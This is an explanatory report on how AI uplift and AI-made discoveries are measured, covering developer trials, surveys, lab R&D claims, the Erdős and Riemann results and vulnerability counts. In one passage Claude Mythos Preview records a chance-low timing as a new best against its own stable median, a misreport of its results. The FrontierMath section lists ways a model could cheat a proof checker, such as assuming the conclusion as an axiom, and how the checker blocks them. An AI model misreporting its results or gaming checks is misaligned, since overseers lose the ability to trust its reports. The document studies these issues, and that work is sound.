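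Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who had early access to Fable 5.2, rates it more favourably, though he also finds that it falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. From a single request, it turned a small keyboard with a few lit keys into a console with six games, without public instructions for the device. Asked to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments were planning. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students, but he stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business.

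Mollick finds that simple errors and hallucinations are no longer the model's main weaknesses. He asked it to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. Mollick and other AI models checked the result and found no major errors. But the first version was a dull website for a fifteen-week course with tests, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model also explained the rhythm of poems confidently without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it had noticed none of them itself.

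Mollick chose his own tasks and had no rubric, so his account is weaker evidence than Epoch's of how often the model succeeds. The two agree on the kind of failure that remains. They differ mainly in that Epoch allowed the models one attempt without help, while Mollick, on the Auden course, looked at each version and asked for another. A model that needs an expert to notice its mistakes cannot replace the expert, but it may still save the expert months of work. Trials of people working with AI are meant to measure that kind of saving.

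## Do people get more done when they use the models?

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the change in a person's speed or output from having AI. An expert who corrects a model's draft in an afternoon may feel that the model saved a week, but can't be sure, because nobody observed how long the expert would have taken alone.

Records of people working with AI don't show how much they would have got done without it. People tend to use models on tasks the models are good at, and the keenest users may have been faster to begin with. A randomised trial avoids both problems by assigning AI to people or tasks at random, so that the two groups are otherwise alike on average.

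### METR's trial of experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes such a trial, which METR ran in early 2025 with 16 developers of large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long every task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on that task. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool or none, and most chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They worked on 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and reported their own times, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested.

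The trial measured:

change in task time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast a 24% reduction, and after the trial they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts had also predicted reductions, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

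The developers had to define each task before the coin flip, which makes the result easier to interpret than those of many earlier field studies. Those studies counted lines of code or finished changes, and AI can increase both without making developers more productive. A program can get longer without doing more, and a developer can split one change into three.

The slowdown may not apply to other people or newer tools. These developers knew their code extremely well, their projects had strict standards, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before. Earlier trials found that beginners gain most. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites an average gain of 14–15% for customer-support staff and 34% for the novices among them. The trial's evidence on self-assessment is harder to dismiss, because people who had just done the work misjudged AI's effect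 by about 40 percentage points.

### Why the follow-up failed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, and announced that the method no longer worked.

| Trial and group | Change in task time with AI | Margin of error |
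|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later ranges include zero, so the data alone are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than these estimates, because by late 2025 many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided entering tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

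Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and two tasks that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to about 19, a reduction of 66%. If the developer submits only the eight small tasks, the trial will measure a reduction of 5%. Random assignment doesn't fix this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

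METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. One participant finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. Others ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

METR believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. It also judges that only a minority of developers and tasks are missing from the data, which limits the bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. Developers therefore seem to have had some idea where AI would help, which makes the tasks they withheld more important. But 12% is far below what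 many of them would have guessed.

### Newer trials

A trial can avoid this problem by giving everyone AI and varying the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

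Participants in the pilot didn't have to give up AI and couldn't choose the task. But the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. Models also do best on work with results that are easy to measure, such as a script's running time, so the newer model's advantage could be smaller in research with a vaguer goal.

Outside software, researchers can still find people willing to work without AI. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Gálvez and Lombardi (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve and allowed only some of them to use an AI assistant. Without AI, people with more education scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than people with less. With AI the gap was 0.139, so the less educated gained about 0.41 standard deviations more from the assistant than the more educated. In a later exercise without AI, differences in underlying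 skill still affected how well people did.

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand, 2026) reports another randomised experiment, in which participants taught themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials. The model raised average performance, but some participants gained much more than others. Skill at getting useful answers out of the model, filtering them and checking them predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. The researchers set the tasks in both experiments, so, like most benchmarks, the experiments leave out much of the context that makes real jobs difficult.

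### What workers report

Surveys give much higher estimates of the gains from AI than trials do. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders, between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

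The gain in speed from AI can differ from the gain in value because AI changes which tasks people take on. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour. Building it by hand would have taken ten hours, so without AI the researcher would never have built it. The task went ten times faster, but if the dashboard is worth only as much as two hours of the researcher's ordinary work, the hour was twice as productive as usual.

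Even the lower figures for value may be too high. Respondents put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, but METR's trial from that period found a slowdown, though among different people. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, possibly because they knew about that trial. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gain.

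The sample is another reason for doubt, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and keen users may have been more likely to reply. The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, which suggests that people really value the tools. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had to estimate the salaries and partly because most of the benefit of faster work goes to the employer.

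### When more code is not more progress

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026. They estimate that engineers who adopted coding agents merged about 24% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) than they would have otherwise. The engineers already had other AI tools, so the figure covers only what the agents added. Engineers chose whether to use the agents, and those who were already writing more code were more likely to try them, so the estimate depends on how well the analysis corrects for such differences.

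The study notes that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose more than software output did. With agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

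Researchers don't agree on what to count either. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the literature on AI coding assistants and found 187 measures related to productivity. A typical study uses five of them. A company could therefore find a large gain on one measure and none on another.

### Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code

According to Anthropic, its contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate how much more research each person was getting done, but others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

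Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and the other half went on work such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. Suppose also that coding can't be substituted for the rest, so that every result needs a fixed amount of both. If AI makes coding x times as fast, then:

uplift = 1 / (0.5/x + 0.5)

If coding took no time, the researcher could spend the freed half of the day on the other work. That would double the number of results and the amount of code needed to produce them. Under these assumptions, code output can at most double.

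Since it rose eightfold, at least one assumption must be wrong. Perhaps coding can replace some of the other work, as when a researcher runs 20 quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Or researchers may be producing a lot of code that they don't need for their results. If the proportions were fixed, at least three quarters of the code would be unnecessary.

Kwa thinks that coding can partly replace other work. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero in the fixed case. If researchers divide their time in the most productive way, then:

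uplift = (0.5 × x^(σ−1) + 0.5)^(1/(σ−1))

rise in code output = x^σ × uplift^(1−σ)

When σ is 1, these formulas reduce to a simpler rule, in which the uplift is the square root of the rise in code output. Setting that rise to eight gives the following results:

| Elasticity, σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
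| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

The estimated uplift hardly changes with how well coding substitutes for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers must have become enormously faster at coding and moved most of their time to other work. If it is a good substitute, they now code nearly all day, and a much smaller speed-up is enough to explain the extra code. Kwa also assumes that AI helps only with coding, so the true uplift could be higher.

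The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers who were allowed to use AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Nate Rush, who worked on that trial, thinks that a twofold uplift is plausible but that one measure can't establish it. He suggests that AI code might use 1.5 times as many lines to do the same work, and that about half of the code left after adjusting for this might have very little value. The eightfold rise would then amount to only about 2.7 times as much useful code, and the square-root rule would give an uplift of 1.6.

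Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the recent growth. Output per person was already 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI wrote most of the code, and it more than tripled in the next six months. This answers the objection about wordiness well, but it is weaker against the one about low-value code, because people write more of that code as it gets easier to produce. After allowing for these doubts, Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 times.

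A lab whose researchers work 2.5 times as fast progresses less than 2.5 times as fast, because experiments also need computing power. Under a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress grows with labour to the power 0.55, multiplying labour by 2.8 would make a lab's research about 1.8 times as fast if its computing power stayed the same. Anthropic estimated in April that AI's effect on its overall pace fell "well short of" a doubling.

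Outsiders have had little chance to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

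### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It said people remained involved even where AI was automating parts of the work.

The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was speaking to the Financial Times and that he also credited AI with the lab's faster release schedule, with four Gemini 4 models released in five weeks. He did not claim that the process runs without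 people.

Both accounts could be true. AI may have begun to help more after the October assessment, and a lab can release models more often without improving them any faster. "A major factor" could also mean a modest speed-up. The October finding is better supported, since it came from a formal assessment and Kavukcuoglu's remark gave no figure for the effect. But the lack of a significant speed-up doesn't prove that AI contributes little. If each advance is harder than the last, a lab may need increasing help to keep the same pace. To measure AI's contribution, a lab would have to make some teams work without it, and it would have the same reason to refuse as the developers who avoided METR's trial.

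## When is a result new, and when is it the model's own?

AI labs find it hard to say how much of their overall progress they owe to AI, and it is just as hard to say for individual results. Calling a result a model's discovery means claiming that it is correct, that nobody knew it already, that it matters to people in the field, and that the model deserves the credit rather than the people using it. Any one of these claims can be false while the other three are true, so each needs its own test.

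### The four tests

A large trial on open mathematical problems produced several kinds of failure. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe how they ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google's Gemini, on 700 problems in December 2025. The problems came from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects questions that Paul Erdős left behind, and the site listed all 700 as open. Aletheia has a step that checks its own answers, and 212 answers passed it. Mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of those:

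| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but not an answer to what Erdős meant to ask | 50 |
| Correct, but already in the literature | 8 |
| Correct and apparently new | 5 |

Most of the 50 misdirected answers came from ambiguous definitions, and others from copying errors or missing conditions that made the problem too easy. In one case the error was in a 1995 paper by Erdős. A computer check would not have caught these failures, because it shows only that a proof is valid for the statement as written, not that the statement is the one people care about.

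The five new answers fail on importance. The team's experts thought none was worth a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of an exercise for graduate students. One later led to a paper, after mathematicians and AI had generalised it together.

An experimental result can also be wrong because of luck. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes a session in which the model finished making a program faster and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code. It measured a time of 7.473 microseconds and recorded it as a new best, but its own notes gave a stable median of about 7.58, so the apparent improvement was due to chance variation between runs.

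### Why an empty search does not prove novelty

In October 2025 an OpenAI researcher announced that thousands of GPT-5 queries had "found solutions to 10 Erdős problems" that Bloom's site listed as open. GPT-5 had located solutions that mathematicians had already published, but many readers thought it had solved the problems itself. The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had asked ChatGPT about one problem and received a reference to a paper, and he and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then did the same for nine others. The solutions were correct, and finding them was useful.

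Readers had also misunderstood the word "open". As Feng and colleagues explain, it means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one.

Even careful searches of this kind can fail. One of Aletheia's answers was already in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have realised that they had settled a question of Erdős's. Another solved a variant of a problem from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. A result may also follow from a more general theorem that nobody has connected with the question, or someone may have worked it out years ago and thought it too minor to publish. Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine new solutions. They reduced the count to five as they searched further and asked outside experts, and they present even that as an upper bound. They found it harder to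 check whether a solution was new than to check the mathematics.

Experts can be wrong about novelty too. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who called the solution to problem 281 "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem. According to Feng and colleagues, the result later turned out to be redundant with the literature. Tao had described the model's proof as "rather different" from earlier ones, so the argument may still have been new.

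Copying is harder to spot in fields where an idea has no exact statement to search for. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for copying in 50 research proposals and papers written by language models, then emailed the researchers whose work seemed to have been copied. Those researchers confirmed that the method in 24% of the documents was a close copy of earlier work or borrowed heavily from it without credit. The share was 36% when cases where the researchers couldn't be reached were included. One proposal took a published method and renamed its parts, changing "weighted adjacency matrix" to "resonance graph". Reviewers in an earlier study had read that proposal without noticing the copying, and on average they had rated AI proposals as more novel than human ones.

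These results are from early 2025, and most of the documents came from a model that is now far out of date. People who expect copying may also see too much of it. In four cases, the source's authors lowered the experts' score by two or more points on a five-point scale, and the 24% figure accounts for this. More seriously, the experts did not examine human papers in the same way, so the study can't establish whether models copied more than people do.

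Gupta and Pruthi also tested automatic detectors on proposals they had made by paraphrasing known papers. Two language models recognised the copying 89% of the time when given both the proposal and its source. They did much worse when they had to find the source with an academic search engine, with one catching 51% of the copied proposals and the other 69%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 proposals it checked.

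This limits how much an empty search can establish. Let r be the chance, before anyone looks, that a result is already in print, and let s be the chance that a search finds an existing source. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the result is in print anyway is:

r(1 − s) / (r(1 − s) + 1 − r)

If a result has a 50% chance of being old before the search, and the search catches 69% of existing sources, an empty search still leaves a 24% chance that the result is old. With a tool that never finds the source, the chance stays at 50%. Repeating the search helps only if the new search looks in different places.

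Even a perfect literature search would not cover everything a model was trained on, because training data can include forum posts, lecture notes and drafts, and developers rarely publish it. Feng and colleagues read the logs of Aletheia's reasoning and found no sign that it had taken its rediscovered solutions from a paper while it worked. They could not rule out that it had absorbed them during training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". A model can also arrive on its own at a result that was already in print, so finding an earlier publication does not prove that the model copied it.

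### Where human skill enters

People can contribute to an AI discovery by choosing the problem, prompting the model, selecting among its outputs and checking them. Choosing a good problem is often a large part of research, and Bloom had already done some of that work for the Erdős problems. Quanta Magazine reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems unclearly, and that Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each.

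The amount of prompting behind a result varies widely. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old without advanced training in mathematics, got a solution to an Erdős problem from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. World-class mathematicians had tried the problem and failed. Price probably supplied none of the mathematics, so the model deserves almost all the credit for the argument.

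Selecting a model's good answers can take far more human work than prompting it. Aletheia's own check discarded 488 of its 700 attempts, but mathematicians still had to find the 13 good answers among the 200 they could grade.

Most announcements leave out the information that would show how much people contributed. According to Epoch AI, developers usually report successes but not failures, often don't disclose the number of attempts or the computing cost, and don't publish the prompts. The Decoder describes a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems that recorded a success rate of only 1% to 2%.

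A credit note can fill some of these gaps. Claude (2026) is the listed author of an August 2026 paper on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. According to its credit note, Claude produced and verified the argument, Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, and two Anthropic mathematicians studied the result and take responsibility for its communication. Readers learn much more from this than from a list of authors, although "guided" could cover anything from encouragement to the key idea.

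### The early claims about Claude Mythos Preview

Who deserves credit for a result often looks different once someone reconstructs how it was produced. In the first weeks that Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview, several claims circulated that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and reports in the system card that each contribution appeared to be real, but "smaller or differently shaped than initially understood". In some cases, the apparent discovery came from the model reliably carrying out an approach that a person had specified. In others, the full timeline made it less clear who had contributed what.

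A result of that kind can be correct, new and useful even if the model is given too much credit for it. The people who made the claims worked at the company that built the model and could see the work up close, yet they overestimated how much of it the model did. Outsiders who read only an announcement are likely to judge this less accurately.

Anthropic does not say how many claims there were or describe any of them. It looked only at claims of success, so it would have missed contributions that nobody noticed. It also used the finding to argue that AI had not doubled its pace of progress, an argument that is stronger if the contributions were smaller. The finding is good evidence that first impressions of who deserves credit are unreliable, but it can't be used to estimate how much the model contributed.

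### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about where the zeta function equals zero. Knowing where those points lie lets mathematicians estimate how many prime numbers there are up to a given size.

The proof is correct. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several checkers had accepted it, including some that outside programmers wrote in different languages. Two of the checkers have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. In *Alpöge/Claude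 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that a separate check found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

It is also new. An earlier proof of this hypothesis would have been noticed, whereas one for an obscure Erdős problem could easily be missed. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that hundreds of papers and books explore what would follow if the hypothesis were true. The only known rival is a 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI and made public on the same day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as a distinct approach that is, by Masullo's account, far from ready.

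The result is important because so much other mathematics depends on it, but the importance of the method is less certain. Mathematicians had long assumed that the hypothesis was true, so they mainly wanted a proof for its new ideas. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, objected two days after the release that nobody had yet drawn general lessons from it. The proof was also far too long to read. Alpöge had said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the true length was about 60,000 pages.

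The length is already less of an obstacle. A 76,000-line version, more than 200 times shorter than the original, appeared on 25 November and also passed Rubinstein's checks. Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, but it is unfinished and still assumes 13 key statements without proving them.

Alpöge and Claude share the credit. Alpöge had wanted to solve the problem since his student days. Mowshowitz reports his timeline, which begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. Alpöge says he saw how to combine two ideas in a simpler setting and guided Claude to the matching situation for the real problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

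He gives one example of what the model added. The proof builds on an argument Sergei Stepanov used to prove a simpler version of the hypothesis. That argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. Mathematicians normally measure multiplicity with derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative. Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with a chain of constructions called theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over prime powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge writes that tens of suggestions struck him this way.

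Alpöge also says that he has little mastery of the area of mathematics in which the proof ended up, and that he released it before he fully understood it. He could hardly have written those parts himself, so this is strong evidence that the model did much of the work. Marcus emphasises the months of guidance from Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, and doubts that current AI could have found the proof alone. Claude's earlier failure to resolve the hypothesis when asked gives this some support. Anthropic called the August paper on the zeta function an "unintended byproduct" of that request. However, that attempt came before OpenAI's October result, so it doesn't show what Claude could have done alone in November.

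Almost everything known about how the work was divided comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude. Claude also drew up the timeline he published. The complete record of their conversations would let other mathematicians judge which ideas came from whom.

### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

The mathematician and the AI company agree on what happened with the Riemann hypothesis, but the origin of the approach behind OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is disputed. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that they can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

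Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been pursuing the same approach with Alpöge as a personal project. By Buckmaster's account, the two of them proved a similar breakdown for related equations on 15 August, with a lot of help from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Rumours about the work spread before they published it, and on 3 September Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI. Three days later, OpenAI told him that an internal model had solved the version of Navier–Stokes with an outside force. Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else working on that version.

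Buckmaster says that OpenAI first described the model as having received only the problem statement, but that it emerged in the same conversation that a whole team had worked on the problem and had first set the model easier ones. Buckmaster also says that OpenAI eventually agreed that it had heard about the unpublished work before sending its first prompt. Buckmaster accuses nobody, and acknowledges not having seen OpenAI's proof and not knowing whether the company had used the data.

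OpenAI denies having seen the work. It also says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026).

Even if OpenAI's denial is accurate, the model may have benefited from Buckmaster and Alpöge's success. A team that hears that others have solved one version of a problem knows where to direct its model, which can save a great deal of searching. In that case, the model would deserve credit for the proof but not for the choice of approach. OpenAI's dated prompts and training records could largely settle the question. Buckmaster attributes the basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had been developing it for years, so part of the credit belongs to them.

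### Do models only recombine what they have read?

A more general objection is that a model only recombines its training data, so even when no user supplied the idea, the credit belongs to the people who wrote that data. Thomas Wolf's complaint that models fill in the blanks between existing facts is one version of this objection.

There is evidence that models rely heavily on earlier work. Feng and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to three Erdős problems seem to follow earlier arguments by the mathematician Carl Pomerance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that the claimed proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

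People usually reply that human discovery works the same way. Buckmaster and Alpöge built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and any mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis would rely on a century of other people's theorems. In a March 2026 interview that Williams quotes, Tao said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or "a new connection between two previously unconnected areas". Such a connection would recombine existing ideas, and Tao gave it as one of the reasons mathematicians prize the problem.

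This reply defeats the broad objection, since a standard that excluded all recombination would also exclude almost every human proof. It does not show that models recombine ideas as well as people do. A narrower objection is that models can combine closely related ideas but can't connect distant ones or introduce a new concept. The Erdős results vary in how close they are to earlier work. One of Aletheia's five new solutions follows immediately from published results. Another uses a classical technique, but the team could not find an earlier human argument that had obviously inspired it.

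Researchers could test the narrower objection by giving models problems whose solutions nobody has published. Anthropic reports one such test in its system card. Claude Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning task, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 found two. Neither model can have read a published solution, though both may have encountered similar ideas in training. One task with five insights is a very small sample. A stricter test would train a model only on texts written before a major discovery and check whether it could make that discovery, but this would be expensive, and a few later texts could easily be included by mistake.

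A fair comparison also needs results for human papers. Experts could repeat Gupta and Pruthi's search for uncredited sources on a mix of human and AI papers, without knowing which was which. If they found such sources equally often in both, heavy borrowing would not be a weakness specific to models.

The best evidence that a concept is new will be that other researchers go on to use it. Mathematicians may simplify the Riemann proof to a long chain of known theorems in a new order, which would make it recombination on a very large scale. But if every shorter version still needs some object that Claude introduced, and mathematicians start using that object on other problems, the narrower objection will be wrong.

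## What have models discovered where results can be checked?

A source of ideas that is usually wrong can still produce dependable results if a good enough check filters out its mistakes. Models have made many of their clearest discoveries in mathematics and software security, which both have such checks.

### How a checker makes an unreliable source dependable

Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs and 50 of them are right. A referee who accepts 90% of the right proofs and 5% of the wrong ones will pass 45 right proofs and about 48 wrong ones. Fewer than half of the 93 accepted proofs are right, even though the referee judged about 95% of the 1,000 correctly. In general, if a share r of the claims is right, and the referee accepts a share a of the right claims and a share b of the wrong ones, then:

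share of accepted claims that are right = ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)

When right claims are rare, the fraction of wrong proofs a referee accepts (b) matters far more than the fraction of right proofs it accepts (a). If the referee accepted every right proof, the share of accepted proofs that are right would rise only from 49% to 51%. If it accepted 0.5% of wrong proofs rather than 5%, that share would rise to 90%. Adding a second referee with the original error rates would raise it from 49% to about 94%, but only if the two made independent mistakes, and a plausible false step tends to fool both.

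A language model can check the results, though perhaps not strictly enough. Aletheia, the Gemini agent described earlier, checked its own answers, but fewer than a third of the answers that passed and that mathematicians could grade were correct.

A proof checker such as Lean accepts no false proofs, so b is zero and every proof it accepts is correct, however unreliable the model is. But it also rejects sound arguments that the model can't write out in full formal detail. Feng and colleagues point out that only a tiny part of the mathematical literature exists in Lean, so a model may have to rebuild standard results before it can use them. If the model formalised half of its 50 correct proofs, the checker would accept 25 proofs, all correct.

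A checker also has to detect cheating. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes a benchmark in which models must prove or disprove 68 open conjectures in Lean. A model could cheat by assuming the conclusion as an axiom, redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial, or proving a similar but easier statement. The checking program compares the submitted statement, and every definition it depends on, with a trusted copy. It then replays the proof in a separate environment that the model cannot access.

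People still have to check whether the formal statement says what the mathematician meant. One of Erdős's problems concerns the "density" of a set, a word with several technical meanings. An agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, while a third version remains open. The proofs were valid, but someone had to decide which version Erdős was asking about.

Checking a theorem's statement is usually much less work than checking its proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 199-page result on the Riemann zeta function whose formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function.

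Proofs in ordinary language take experts far more time to check than proofs in Lean. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems whose solutions are not yet public, brought 30 reviewers together for two days in October to grade five systems on ten problems. The reviewers also judged things that Lean does not check, and found that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions gave adequate credit to earlier work.

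### Software vulnerabilities

In August 2026 METR examined whether the overall pace of discovery had changed since January 2026, when AI's effects might have become visible. *How much has discovery accelerated?* reports a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, a likely one in mathematics and no clear one in optimisation. AI agents collected and analysed the data. METR audited their work but expects some mistakes remain.

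A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into a system or disrupt it. Even an unreliable model can be useful for finding vulnerabilities, because a working attack proves that the flaw is real. According to Anthropic's account, quoted by METR, engineers with no security training asked Claude Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning.

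The table gives METR's counts for four sources. cURL is a program for transferring data over the internet, and OpenSSL is a library that encrypts such data.

| Source | Disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | With an AI credit in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 |

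The annual rate of disclosures rose about eightfold for cURL, elevenfold for OpenSSL and two and a half to three times for Firefox and Microsoft. Another nine of the OpenSSL flaws came from people or firms with links to AI, but METR could not verify how they found these flaws. Flaws credited to AI account for most of the increase at cURL and OpenSSL but little of it at Firefox and Microsoft. The people who found the other flaws there may have used AI without saying so, or they may have searched harder by ordinary means because they feared AI-assisted attacks.

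The extra discoveries are less important than their number suggests. Of the 15 cURL flaws with an AI credit, 12 were rated low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The security firm VulnCheck found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities grew by 45% in the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers were known to have used grew by only 10%. Attacks can follow a disclosure by months or years, though, so the second figure may still rise.

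METR's series also leaves out the reports that maintainers rejected, so it can't show what share of AI reports were valid. The lower that share, the more reports maintainers have to read to find each flaw. cURL's volunteers would have had to read 300 AI reports to find their 15 flaws if one in 20 were valid, but only about 17 if nine in ten were.

### Mathematics and optimisation up to August

METR counted solutions to mathematical problems on five well-known lists, including David Hilbert's from 1900 and Ben Green's 100 open problems. In 2026, AI had helped settle three of them by August. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which Levent Alpöge disproved with Claude by finding an explicit counterexample. METR considers this weak evidence that progress has sped up, because such problems are rarely solved. Mathematicians had been settling just under two of Green's problems a year.

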